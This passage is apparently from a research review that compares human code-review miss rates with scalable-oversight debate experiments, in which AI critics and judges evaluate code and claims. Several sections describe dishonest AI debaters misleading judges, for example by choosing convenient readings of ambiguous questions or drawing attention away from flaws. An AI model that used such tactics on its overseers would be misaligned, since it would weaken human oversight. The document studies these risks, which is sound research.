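The study's result on speed has a similar weakness. Reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour found more defects per line than average, while those who read more than 450 found fewer than average in 87% of cases. But both speed and defects per line depend on the number of lines. A block of 1,000 lines that needs no careful reading raises the measured speed and lowers the number of defects found per line, however carefully the reviewer reads the rest.

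The 60-minute limit is mostly calculated from two other limits. The CM Crossroads article argues that if nobody should review more than 400 lines at once, or read faster than 400 lines an hour, nobody should review for more than an hour. That doesn't follow, because someone who reads 400 lines at a careful 200 an hour needs two hours. The article adds that performance at any concentrated task generally drops after 60 to 90 minutes, but cites no study that measured this.

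The longer write-up says that detection rates plummet after that time, but it also reports that reviewers found defects at a fairly constant hourly rate regardless of the size of the review, with fewer than 20 an hour in 94% of reviews. If long sessions tired reviewers, the hourly rate should have been noticeably lower in the largest reviews, unless reviewers rushed through them.

Another Cisco result shows why defect density is a poor substitute for detection rate. In about 15% of the reviews, the author had added notes explaining the change. Reviewers of these changes never found more than 30 defects per thousand lines and usually found none. The authors may have fixed their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the reviewers may have only checked that the code did what the notes said and stopped asking whether that was the right thing for it to do.

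Smart Bear read 300 of these reviews and chose the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes or raised questions about other parts of the code. Based on his own experience, Conley found the second more convincing, and he wanted to know how often reviewers had found defects in the lines with notes. The question matters for debate because the judge always reads the code with someone's explanation of it, and in the bank's case one of the explanations is wrong.

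The Cisco study gives sensible practical advice but no detection rate for any length of code. Better evidence on length alone is scarce. Panko notes that researchers had not systematically varied module size in experiments. The closest evidence he cites is a report by Barnard and Price that inspectors found 72% more errors when modules were smaller.

### Attention across a long review

A much larger data set suggests that reviewers spread their attention thinly over big changes, though it is weaker evidence of how many defects they miss as a result. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) studied 330,343 multi-file pull requests from 182 open-source projects. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer asks a project to accept. Each additional file lowered the odds that a given file received a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, the odds for a file in a ten-file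 request are about half those for a file in a two-file request.

Fewer comments per file need not mean more missed defects, so Rahman and colleagues checked whether the next pull request to change a file also fixed a bug in it. If it did, they counted the earlier review as having missed a bug. This test is very rough, because the fix may concern an older bug or one that nobody could have seen in the earlier change. By this test, 57% of the files had a missed bug, which is implausibly high for a miss rate.

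The results also don't support the rule that smaller requests are always better. In requests that changed two or three files, more than 60% of the files later needed a fix, compared with only 35% in requests that changed ten files and more than 59% in the largest requests. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes may give reviewers too little context. Another possible explanation is that urgent repairs tend to be small and to need further repair. The sharp drop at ten files may also come from something peculiar to those requests.

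The order of the files had a very small effect. Review tools usually list files alphabetically. The share of files with a later bug fix rose from 56.7% for the first file to 61.5% for the thirtieth, but only large pull requests have a thirtieth file, so some of that difference may be due to the size of the pull request. The average positions of files with and without later fixes differed by 0.044 standard deviations.

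*First Come First Served* (2022) found a much larger effect in a controlled experiment. Participants reviewed a code change with one defect in the first file and another in the last, and were randomly assigned to one file order or the reverse. Thirty-four participants found one of the defects, a mishandled corner case, when it was in the first file, but only 18 found it when it was in the last. Rahman and colleagues report that there were 106 participants. If about half saw each order, roughly 64% found the defect in the first file and 34% in the last.

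This is the best evidence here that reading conditions change detection, because the code and the defect were the same and random assignment should have made the groups similar. However, the paper's conclusion reports the effect only for the corner case, not for the other defect, a missing "break" statement. Late in a review, readers may find it easier to spot a missing statement than to work out an unusual input.

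Changing the order of files can also help reviewers. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) describes an earlier evaluation in which 29 expert reviewers made 23% more comments when a tool reordered the files. They were also more accurate at picking out the files that needed attention.

Detection may have dropped between the first and last file because participants wanted to finish, rather than because they were tired. Rahman and colleagues report that participants spent significantly less time on later files. If impatience was the cause, a rule about how long to spend on each file might be enough, whereas tired reviewers would need rest.

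Psychologists have studied fatigue more directly in tests of vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for up to two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. The task was monotonous and gave people nothing to work out, so it probably resembles watching a radar screen more than reading code. The result supports taking breaks during a long review, but we can't use it to estimate when a programmer's detection rate begins to fall or by how much.

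A judge who reviews one short function shouldn't reach that point, but one who decides forty debates in a day might well. The reviewing load then comes from the number of cases, so making each case smaller doesn't reduce it unless the judge also handles fewer of them.

### Missed security defects in Chromium OS

A study of real security defects suggests that the number of lines a reviewer sees matters less than the amount of code they have to understand. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) compared 516 reviews in which reviewers caught a security defect with 374 in which they missed one. All the reviews came from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system.

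The researchers collected the caught and missed defects separately, so we can't conclude from these numbers that reviewers missed 42% of the defects. For the caught defects, they searched the comments in about 405,000 reviews for security-related words and checked the results by hand. For the missed ones, they took 239 security defects from the project's bug tracker and traced them back to the changes that introduced them. A different search would have produced a different ratio, and neither search could include defects nobody has discovered.

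This design is better for comparing the conditions under which reviewers caught and missed defects. The number of directories (folders) a change touched was the strongest predictor in the statistical model, and reviewers were less likely to catch a defect when a change touched more directories. The number of directories correlated closely with the number of files and lines, so Paul and colleagues kept only directories, of the three, in the model. The result therefore supports an effect of size or spread, but doesn't show which of them makes defects harder to catch.

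Reviewers also caught more defects in reviews that took longer, but this is weak evidence that reading slowly helps. The researchers measured the time from the start of a review until the project merged or abandoned the change, which includes nights, weekends and waiting for replies. Finding a defect also makes a review longer, because the author has to fix it.

More surprisingly, reviewers who had done more reviews missed more defects. They may have been overloaded, or colleagues may have sent them the hardest changes. The data on past reviews can't distinguish between these explanations, but the result doesn't support the idea that practice alone makes a good reviewer.

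The kind of defect made a great difference.

| Kind of security defect | Caught in review | Missed in review |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Incorrect calculation | 65 | 17 |
| Failure to check input properly | 9 | 72 |
| Use of a resource after releasing it | 3 | 62 |

Paul and colleagues explain that reviewers tended to catch defects that can usually be recognized from a few lines of context. To recognize the others, reviewers had to run the code or understand more of the program. For example, code that releases a resource and code that later uses it may each look correct alone, but together they make a defect.

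The keyword search for caught defects probably exaggerates the contrast. The keywords included the names of some dangerous functions, so the search would easily find comments about those, but it could miss a reviewer who caught an input defect by asking "what if this is empty?" Still, the explanation is plausible, and it suggests that cutting the text down to eight lines helps a judge only if those lines contain most of what the judge needs to know. The February function meets that condition, given the rule about leap years.

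### Whether slow reading is the cause

Slow reviews find more defects per line, but part of the reason could be that writing up defects takes time. Suppose a reviewer reads 600 lines an hour and spends four minutes writing up each defect. If they find nothing in 600 lines, the review takes an hour and the recorded speed is 600 lines an hour. If they find 15 defects, it takes two hours and the recorded speed is 300 lines an hour. Slower reading seems to have found more defects, although the reviewer read at the same speed and with the same care both times.

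Weller's comparison is less vulnerable to this problem because it uses how fast people prepared before the inspection meeting. People may note errors while they prepare, but they discuss most of them later. Slower preparation also went with finding more defects, though teams may have prepared more slowly when the code looked difficult.

A convincing test of whether reading speed affects detection would randomly assign reviewers different amounts of time to review the same code with the same planted defects. The speed records described here compare different reviews, in which people mostly seem to have set their own pace. The experiment on file order did use random assignment, and participants spent less time on the last file and found the corner case there less often. But the file's position may also have affected how tired they were or how much of the change they already understood when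 they reached it.

Slow reading probably helps. People need time to work out what an unfamiliar condition does, and Kemerer and Paulk still found an effect of speed after adjusting for ability. But Russell's nearly fivefold difference probably overstates what a judge would gain by slowing from 750 to 150 lines an hour, because the slower reviews may have covered worse code and included more time spent on defects. Requiring an indifferent judge to look at the screen for longer may achieve very little.

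All of these speeds come from pieces of code longer than a final question. At 150 lines an hour, eight lines take just over three minutes, and at 50 lines an hour they take almost ten. The Cisco study's write-up advises spending at least five minutes even on a single line, which falls between the two. Five minutes is about right if the judge only has to check a function against a rule about leap years, but too short if the judge also has to learn how the rest of the program uses the function.

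At 150 lines an hour, one person needs about 67 hours to read the bank's 10,000 lines once. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält, 2025) puts developers' reviewing time at 10% to 20% of their working hours, or four to eight hours of a 40-hour week. The bank's program would therefore take up all of one developer's reviewing time for about eight to seventeen weeks. At 750 lines an hour, the reading would take 13 hours, but if Russell's figures carried over, the developer would find only about a fifth as many defects. A judge who spent an hour on the February function would use less than 2% of the time needed to read the whole program at 150 lines an hour.

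## Finding a fault and checking a fault that someone points out

Most of the detection rates above come from people who had to search for faults. The judge in the bank's debate doesn't have to search, so those rates probably understate how often a judge would recognize the same fault. The size of the difference depends on why reviewers miss faults.

### Three ways to miss a fault

A reviewer may never look properly at the faulty line, or may look at it without recognizing the fault. They may also recognize the fault and then let someone talk them out of it. To report the fault they have to avoid all of these, so

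detection rate = P(looks) × P(recognizes the fault, having looked) × P(keeps to that view)

Suppose a reviewer working alone notices the relevant line 50% of the time and, once they notice it, judges it correctly 90% of the time. Their detection rate is 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%. If somebody points out the line, the reviewer always looks at it, and the detection rate rises to 90%, even though they know no more about leap years than before.

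| Cause of the miss | Example | Effect of an opponent who attacks the code |
|---|---|---|
| Not looking | The reviewer skims past the February function | Removes this cause, if the opponent names the right function |
| Not recognizing | The reviewer believes every fourth year is a leap year | Reduces it, if the judge can check the opponent's explanation |
| Being talked out of it | The reviewer has doubts but accepts the reply that the code is correct | Can counter the reply, but without a debate there would often be no reply |

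The rate rises to 90% only if people who would have overlooked the line judge it as well as people who would have noticed it. They may well be worse, because one reason people notice a line is that it looks wrong to them. If they recognize the fault only 60% of the time, the overall rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 75%. If a clever reply then changes the minds of one in ten of those who were right, the rate drops to about 68%, which is still much better than 45%.

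Pointing to a line also increases false alarms. Suppose the same reviewer mistakenly reports a fault in 10% of the correct lines they examine closely. While searching, they closely examine a given correct line half of the time, so they report a fault in it 5% of the time. If a critic claims that the line is faulty, they always examine it closely and report a fault 10% of the time, or more if the claim makes them suspicious.

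### Telling reviewers what kind of flaw to look for

Three experiments gave reviewers a hint about a flaw without showing them the line that contained it. Braz and colleagues asked some participants to focus on security. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, everyone first reviewed the code without a hint, and the researchers then told them that it contained a vulnerability, but not which kind. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) showed some of their 85 developers an earlier reviewer's comment about one bug and recorded whether they found a second bug of the same kind.

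| Flaw | Hint | Found without the hint | Found with the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords written to an error log | Focus on security | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| Passwords protected by MD5, a method that attackers can break | Focus on security | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| User input placed directly in a database query (SQL injection) | There is a vulnerability | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
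| A quantity that users can make negative to their advantage | There is a vulnerability | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |
| A crash when a value is missing | A comment on a similar bug | 2 of 17 (12%) | 13 of 21 (62%) |

The eightfold gain that Braz and colleagues reported is an odds ratio across both password flaws. In percentage points, the gain was 43 for the error log and 40 for MD5. For SQL injection and the negative quantity, the same people reviewed the code twice, so the last column includes those who found the flaw the first time. A second look might have helped even without a warning, but the warning probably mattered more than the extra time, because the code also contained an ordinary bug and nobody who missed it the first time found it on the second look.

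Every hint helped, but many people who got one still missed the flaw. Among those whom Braz and colleagues had told to focus on security, the most common reason people gave for missing the error log was that they overlooked it (six mentions, against four for lack of knowledge). For MD5, it was lack of knowledge (seven mentions). Pointing to the line would probably have helped most of the people who overlooked the log. But someone who has never heard that MD5 is broken may not see a problem even when looking at the right line. They need a critic to tell them, and some way to confirm that the critic is right.

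People gave these reasons after the researchers had explained the flaws to them, and "I overlooked it" may be easier to admit than "I didn't know". The counts are also small. But they suggest that a single miss rate can combine very different problems, and that a critic can solve only some of them by pointing to the flawed line.

Eight participants who missed the negative quantity said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. If they had been asked only whether the code was faulty, they would have given the right answer for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out that studies of AI oversight have mostly measured whether judges reach the right verdict, and far less often whether they identify the real flaw. A debate about one named function makes it less likely that judges will reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, because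 a bug elsewhere doesn't count.

The result from Spadini and colleagues has a more specific explanation. Developers usually assume that whoever calls a function will supply the values it needs, so they don't check for missing ones. The comment evidently reminded them that a missing value could be a fault. It didn't clearly affect whether they found a different kind of bug in the same code (14 of 21 did with the comment, 14 of 17 without it). When the comment concerned a kind of bug that developers normally look for, it didn't help them find another bug of that kind either. A hint seems to help most when it concerns something the reviewer would not have considered. The size of the effect is very uncertain because the groups had only about 20 people each. The odds of finding the second missing-value bug were 12 times as high with the comment, but the data are compatible with anything from 2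 to 68 times.

All of these hints were true. Three people noticed the SQL injection the first time but were not confident that it was a problem, and they reported it only after the warning. A false warning might similarly have led people to report correct code that they had doubts about, but none of the three experiments tested this.

### Pointing to the fault itself

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, studied something closer to the judge's task. They planted 48 problems in 12 programs of 75 to 528 lines, and 29 developers wrote 72 reviews of the programs. The developers wrote a third of the reviews unaided. For another third, they started from comments that named every planted problem. The researchers had written these comments but presented them as the output of an AI tool. One comment, for instance, said that the code converted numbers to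 hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16, which anyone who knows what hexadecimal means can check in seconds.

Unaided developers reported a median of 50% of the planted problems. Those who started from the comments usually reported all of them.

This resembles the jump from 45% to 90% in the example above, but all the comments about planted problems were true, so a developer who kept every comment without reading it would also have scored 100%. The developers do seem to have checked the comments, since their reviews took about as long as unaided ones, which Tufano and colleagues attribute to the time needed to understand each comment and compare it with the code. But most of the planted problems made the code harder to maintain without making it wrong, and a reviewer has little reason to resist a suggestion to shorten a method. The experiment is good evidence that people accept true criticism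 of code, but it doesn't show how often they would reject false criticism.

For the remaining reviews, developers started from comments by GPT-4, then a leading AI model. They kept 89% of the issues it raised. This doesn't necessarily mean they trusted it too much, since many of the issues were valid but trivial, such as requests for more explanatory notes. GPT-4 had identified only 42% of the planted problems on average, and the finished reviews contained a median of 50%, the same as reviews written without help. The developers concentrated on the lines GPT-4 had mentioned and found few of the planted problems it had missed.

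So pointing to one line can take attention away from others. This wouldn't hurt the judge in the bank's debate, who has to rule on only one function. But if the second system attacks a sound function and overlooks a faulty one, the judge can rule correctly and the bank will still accept a faulty program.

### AI critics at work

People who read AI-written critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws than people without them, according to 2022 work by Saunders and others that Recchia and colleagues cite. In June 2024 OpenAI presented CriticGPT, a model that looked for bugs in code written by other models. It helped people find bugs, but critics of this kind also reported bugs that didn't exist.

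*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, December 2025) describes CriticGPT as an influence on its methods, but one that was built for simpler tasks and was unsuitable for practical use. OpenAI's newer reviewer could search the whole codebase and run the code. With these abilities, GPT-5 found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines. A human judge would presumably benefit from the same access when the disputed lines depend on code elsewhere.

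In October 2025 the system was reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day from outside OpenAI. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, and 46% of those comments led to a change in the code, compared with 53% of its comments on code written by people. These last two percentages don't measure accuracy, because an author may ignore a comment that is correct but unimportant, or make a harmless change because that is quicker than arguing.

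Trębacz and colleagues deliberately let the reviewer miss some real bugs in order to reduce false alarms, since developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. In their account, a comment is worth making if

p × S − V − (1 − p) × F > 0

where p is the probability that the comment is correct, S is the cost it saves if so, V is the cost of checking it and F is the damage from a false alarm. If a real bug would cost an hour, checking takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20, the reviewer should speak up when it is more than 37.5% sure.

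A critic in a debate has a different incentive, because it is rewarded for convincing the judge. Suppose it gets +1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 for agreeing that the code is sound. Attacking sound code then earns a positive score on average if the judge would uphold more than half of such attacks. OpenAI's designers can tune their reviewer to avoid false alarms, but in a debate the judge has to reject false alarms often enough to discourage them.

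Checking a comment can also be much harder than the hexadecimal example suggests. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to tell whether a review comment on someone else's code was correct. Several times, she had thought a comment on her own code was wrong and discovered only after an hour of investigation that the AI reviewer was right. Under the ten-minute limit that Barnes and colleagues set for their judges, she would have ruled for the wrong side, even though no opponent had tried to mislead her.

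### When a critic helps an AI judge

Elasky and colleagues used AI models in every role to test the full sequence of answer, criticism and verdict. A stronger model answered a programming problem or a logic puzzle about patterns in coloured grids. A copy of that model then argued for or against the answer, depending on whether it agreed. A weaker model read the problem, answer and arguments and judged whether the answer was right. For comparison, the weaker model also judged answers after reading only the answering model's defence, a setup known as consultancy.

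The gains in the table below are in percentage points of macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself instead of summarizing the debaters' arguments, based on a review of transcripts in which it reached the correct verdict.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
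|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in three pairings and made no measurable difference in two. In the three where it helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first message. Judges who saw only that message gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases.

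One of their programming problems shows how a critic can help. The task was to build a tree, a branching structure of n points, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given number s. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the program rejected s as impossible only if it was less than n. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs from the problem statement, found that they worked, and accepted the program. The critic gave the correct minimum and a test case, n = 3 and s = 3, which the program doesn't reject even though the total must be at least 5. The judge worked out the minimum for itself, traced the case and rejected the program.

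That judge had been checking, but with inputs that couldn't reveal the fault. The critic supplied an input that exposed it, as the bank's second system does by naming the year 2100.

The failures are at least as informative for human judges. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a program that was correct for every input from 1 upward but wrongly printed 4 for an input of 0. The critic pointed this out, but the judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table of checks that included a special rule for zero, which the program did not contain. It then found the program correct and dismissed the objection with high confidence. Rereading the code would have been enough to catch the mistake.

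Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checks the criticism. In both unsuccessful pairings the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge also checked less once a critic was present. We therefore can't tell which of the two mattered, or whether either alone would have made debate fail. The experiment also had only five pairings. In the successful code pairing, the original prompt encouraged scepticism and made the judge reject many right answers in consultancy. With a simpler prompt, the gain from debate was only 7.3 points.

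In the three successful pairings, the judges scored within 3 points of the critic, as they would have if they had copied its view. The transcripts suggest that these judges did check, but a critic that was often wrong on purpose would be a better test. The critics here were free to agree with the answer, and most of their errors were approvals of wrong answers, not invented faults in right ones. So the judges' nearly unchanged rate of rejecting right answers is encouraging about well-meaning critics, but it is weak evidence about how judges would handle a critic rewarded for false accusations.

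### Judges who hear the flaw and still miss it

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, read 24 debate transcripts in which their best AI judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had chosen the wrong answer.

Half of these debates concerned short logic problems, such as whether it follows from a list of rules that a cat named Fae is not herbivorous. In 11 of the 12, the judge itself made a logical error. Often the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge still failed to recognize it (Kenton and colleagues don't say how often this happened).

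The other 12 debates concerned questions that tempt people and AI models to repeat popular misconceptions, and the causes were more varied.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Debates |
|---|---|
| The question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer | 6 |
| The honest debater argued badly | 2 |
| The judge was inattentive, and the dishonest debater drew it to only part of the question | 2 |
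| The judge made a logical error | 1 |
| The judge needed outside facts that it couldn't obtain | 1 |

The two cases of misdirection matter for the comparison with code review because an honest critic can direct the judge's attention to the right place, but a dishonest debater can also draw it away. Strictly limiting the dispute to one named function would reduce such misdirection, as would asking a question with only one reasonable interpretation.

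Kenton and colleagues selected only wrong verdicts, so the 24 transcripts can't be used to estimate an error rate. Gemini 1.5 Pro is also much less capable than the models that Elasky and colleagues used, and the best of their judges checked the critic's claims almost every time. The transcripts are evidence that a judge can reach the wrong verdict even after someone names the flaw, and that a judge can fail at simple logic, but they don't show that these failures are common.

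In the main experiment in the same work, Gemini 1.5 Pro judged debates between copies of itself on questions for which it had the same information as the debaters. It was less accurate than when it answered the questions alone, presumably because the dishonest debater talked it out of some correct answers. One side in each debate had to defend a wrong answer, however weak the case for it. Among the weaker judges, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with a debate than alone, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference, and Gemma 7B, the weakest, did worse.

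Kenton and colleagues also found that asking judges to reason step by step before the verdict either made no difference or reduced accuracy. They suspect that weaker judges relied on their own poor reasoning instead of the debaters' better arguments. This seems to conflict with the advice that judges should check for themselves, but checking probably helps only judges who can do it correctly. Elasky and colleagues noticed that their least capable judges checked less often and made more mistakes when they did. So for a human judge, the critic's objection has to end in a check the judge can do, such as dividing 2100 by 400.

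### False accusations, persuasive replies and questions without a test

None of the experiments above with human reviewers reproduces the bank's debate, in which either side could be lying. The closest human evidence on a mix of true and false claims is Dong and colleagues' study of teaching videos, in which experts judged one AI-written score at a time. The experts didn't have to search for the claim, yet they accepted 56% of the badly wrong scores. They were given the AI system's reasons for each score but no argument against it. Narrowing the question to one claim evidently doesn't guarantee a low miss rate unless somebody also explains what is wrong with the claim.

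The following experiment would settle the matter for code. Developers would see a function and a claim that it contains a particular fault, and in half of the cases the function would be sound. Some would also read a defence of the function, which would have to be misleading when the function was faulty. Comparing these developers' miss and false alarm rates with those of developers who had to search for faults themselves would separately measure the gain from having a fault pointed out and the loss from persuasion.

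The replies in the AI experiments were also milder than a trained debater's would be. Elasky and colleagues used models that had not been trained to win debates, and Kenton and colleagues note that their debaters had been trained to be honest, which may have weakened the dishonest side. A debater that has practised against a particular judge could exploit that judge's biases. Recchia and colleagues point out that even without such practice, training by debate could reward choosing a wrong answer if it is easier to defend, because an expert may recognize the right answer without being able to explain all the reasons for it.

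A judge can often settle a dispute about code by running the code on an input. Elasky and colleagues chose programming and logic puzzles because a computer can check the answers, and they don't claim that their findings carry over to tasks that lack such a check.

In trial debates about mathematics olympiad problems, models often reached the correct final answer through reasoning that made no sense. If a critic pointed out a false step, the judge could correctly confirm that it was false and then give the wrong verdict by rejecting the answer. The same can happen with code if the critic attacks the author's explanation of a function that works, so the bank's judge should rule on what the function returns.

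A judge may have no test to run on a research plan or a medical recommendation. A critic can still point to a doubtful assumption, which saves the judge from having to find it. But deciding whether the assumption is false may take the same expertise as writing the plan.

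## How often human judges of debates are wrong

In six experiments, people who judged debates chose the wrong answer between 12% and 42% of the time. The debates were about short stories, COVID-19 and technology, not code, and the judges had to settle a whole question instead of one small part of it. But unlike studies of code review, these experiments had two opponents who each tried to win the judge over.

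### Judges who could read the story

The first two experiments found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked 194 judges to answer questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. Writers who had read the text argued for one of the two in at most 500 characters and chose up to three quotations as evidence. For each judge who picked the answer they defended, writers earned 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend. The judges could see the whole text but had only 90 seconds to choose.

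Judges who had only the story were right 63% to 70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. When they also had the quotations, they were right 72% to 74% of the time. When they had the arguments too, they were right 68% to 72% of the time, so the arguments didn't help and may have made the judges slightly less accurate.

Each writer had argued without answering the other side, so nobody pointed out when an argument misused a quotation. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) therefore added a round of rebuttals. Its judges were the better-performing half of 32 people from a trial round. They had up to five minutes per judgement and could abstain. Judges who saw the story and the quotations were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. Those who also read the arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2% of the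 time and wrong 20.7%, a difference that could easily be chance. Excluding abstentions, 22% of the verdicts after a debate were wrong.

### Judges who could not

The results changed in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), which used the same kind of question but let judges learn about the story only from the debaters. The debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine, and on average they revealed 3.5% of the story. Nineteen people, most from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges.

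Before a debate, the judges nearly always gave each answer a probability close to 50%. They were right in 84% of the 154 debates. The comparison was again consultancy, in which a single debater defended a wrong answer half of the time. Judges were right in 74% of those sessions, and dishonest consultants fooled them 40% of the time.

Some of the 16% of wrong verdicts were hardly the judges' fault. The debaters rated some of the official answers as arguable or plainly wrong, and Michael and colleagues estimated from these ratings that even a perfect judge would have scored only about 92.5%.

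They also looked for the causes of each wrong verdict and often found more than one. In 46% of cases, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument that the honest debater made. In 29%, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition. In a third of cases, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind, so neither debater could answer the judge's final reasoning. Irving and colleagues had warned against stopping when the judge feels ready, but the scoring in this experiment encouraged it by deducting points for every extra round.

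Judges also differed a lot in accuracy. The top two judged 36 debates between them and were right every time. Everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Some of that spread is luck, because there were only 19 judges and each judged only a few debates.

The debaters in this experiment were people. When GPT-4 replaced them, judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after a consultancy, so having an opponent made no measurable difference. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story as people did and often repeated the same quotations, so an opponent added little evidence. It was also poor at defending wrong answers, which left judges with less need for an opponent to expose them.

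A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got a better result with better AI debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, they had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and pick the most persuasive one. They trained 30 judges, kept the 21 who gave the best explanations and agreed most with the others, and let them practise for five weeks. In the final test, the judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

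Letting judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy. Khan and colleagues read the debates that ended in a wrong verdict and found that the most common cause was that the honest debater had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

### Judges who started with an opinion

A judge may well already have a view on a question about leap years, though hardly anyone has one about an obscure science-fiction story. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges decided whether claims were true or false, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds and cited sources.

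The judges were right 63.2% of the time before the debates and 70.1% after them. With consultancy, their accuracy barely changed, from 61.4% to 60.0%, but this result averages large gains and large losses. The numbers below combine sessions in which the consultant agreed with the judge's first answer and sessions in which it disagreed.

| Position of the consultant | Sessions | Judge wrong before | Judge wrong after |
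|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 218 | 38% | 16% |
| Incorrect | 230 | 39% | 63% |

The consultant was about as good at misleading judges as at correcting them. When judges started with the right answer and an incorrect consultant disagreed, about half of them gave up their answer.

Judges were less likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one when they heard from an opponent, especially if they held mainstream views. Judges with those views made this switch in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies, which have no opponent. Debate was less effective at correcting confident judges. Of the judges who began with a wrong answer, 62% of those with low confidence changed to the right one, compared with 33% of those with high confidence.

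Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, went further in choosing judges who were likely to be wrong. Their 507 participants, in five experiments, judged statements about ten developments in science and technology. For each development, about half the participants held a false general belief, such as that nobody has built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. The researchers wrote the specific statements so that people with the false belief would tend to choose the false statement.

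In the main debate experiment, each of 92 people picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Thirty-eight of them (41.3%) were right before the debate and 53 (57.6%) after it. Nineteen people changed from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. In the consultancy experiment, with 80 people, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

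That is good evidence that the debates moved people toward the truth, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. With 92 people, the data are compatible with a true accuracy of about 47% to 67%. The group's accuracy before the debate was also unusually low. In two other experiments by Carro and colleagues, participants read the same kind of debate and gave a verdict before discussing it with anyone. Across all three groups, 157 of 324 people (48%) were right before the debate and 190 (59%) after it. About 10 percentage points is probably a better estimate of the gain than 16.

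The debates didn't fully correct the false beliefs. Among people in the main experiment who started with the right general belief, accuracy rose from 62% to 70%. Among those who started with the false one, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so more than half of them still chose the wrong statement after an honest debater had told them why it was wrong.

The researchers also tested several kinds of panel.

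| Kind of panel | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three judges | 43.1% | 62.5% | No discussion |
| Vote of three judges, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | No discussion |
| People who discussed the debate with each other | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| People who discussed it with two AI systems | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

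The votes came from 72 groups that Carro and colleagues formed afterwards from people who had read the same debate, not from real panels. The two rows on voting give the share of groups that were right, and the two rows on discussion give the share of individuals who were right. Discussion among people made hardly any difference. The small gain from discussion with AI systems could be due to chance, and each of those systems was instructed to defend one of the two statements.

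### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Judges | What the judge could check | Right without debate | Right after consultancy | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 194 | The whole story, for 90 seconds | 72–74% | Not tested | 68–72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 16 | The whole story, for up to five minutes | 75% | Not tested | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues | 19 | Genuine quotations | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
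| Khan and colleagues | 21 | Genuine quotations | 60% | 78% | 88% |
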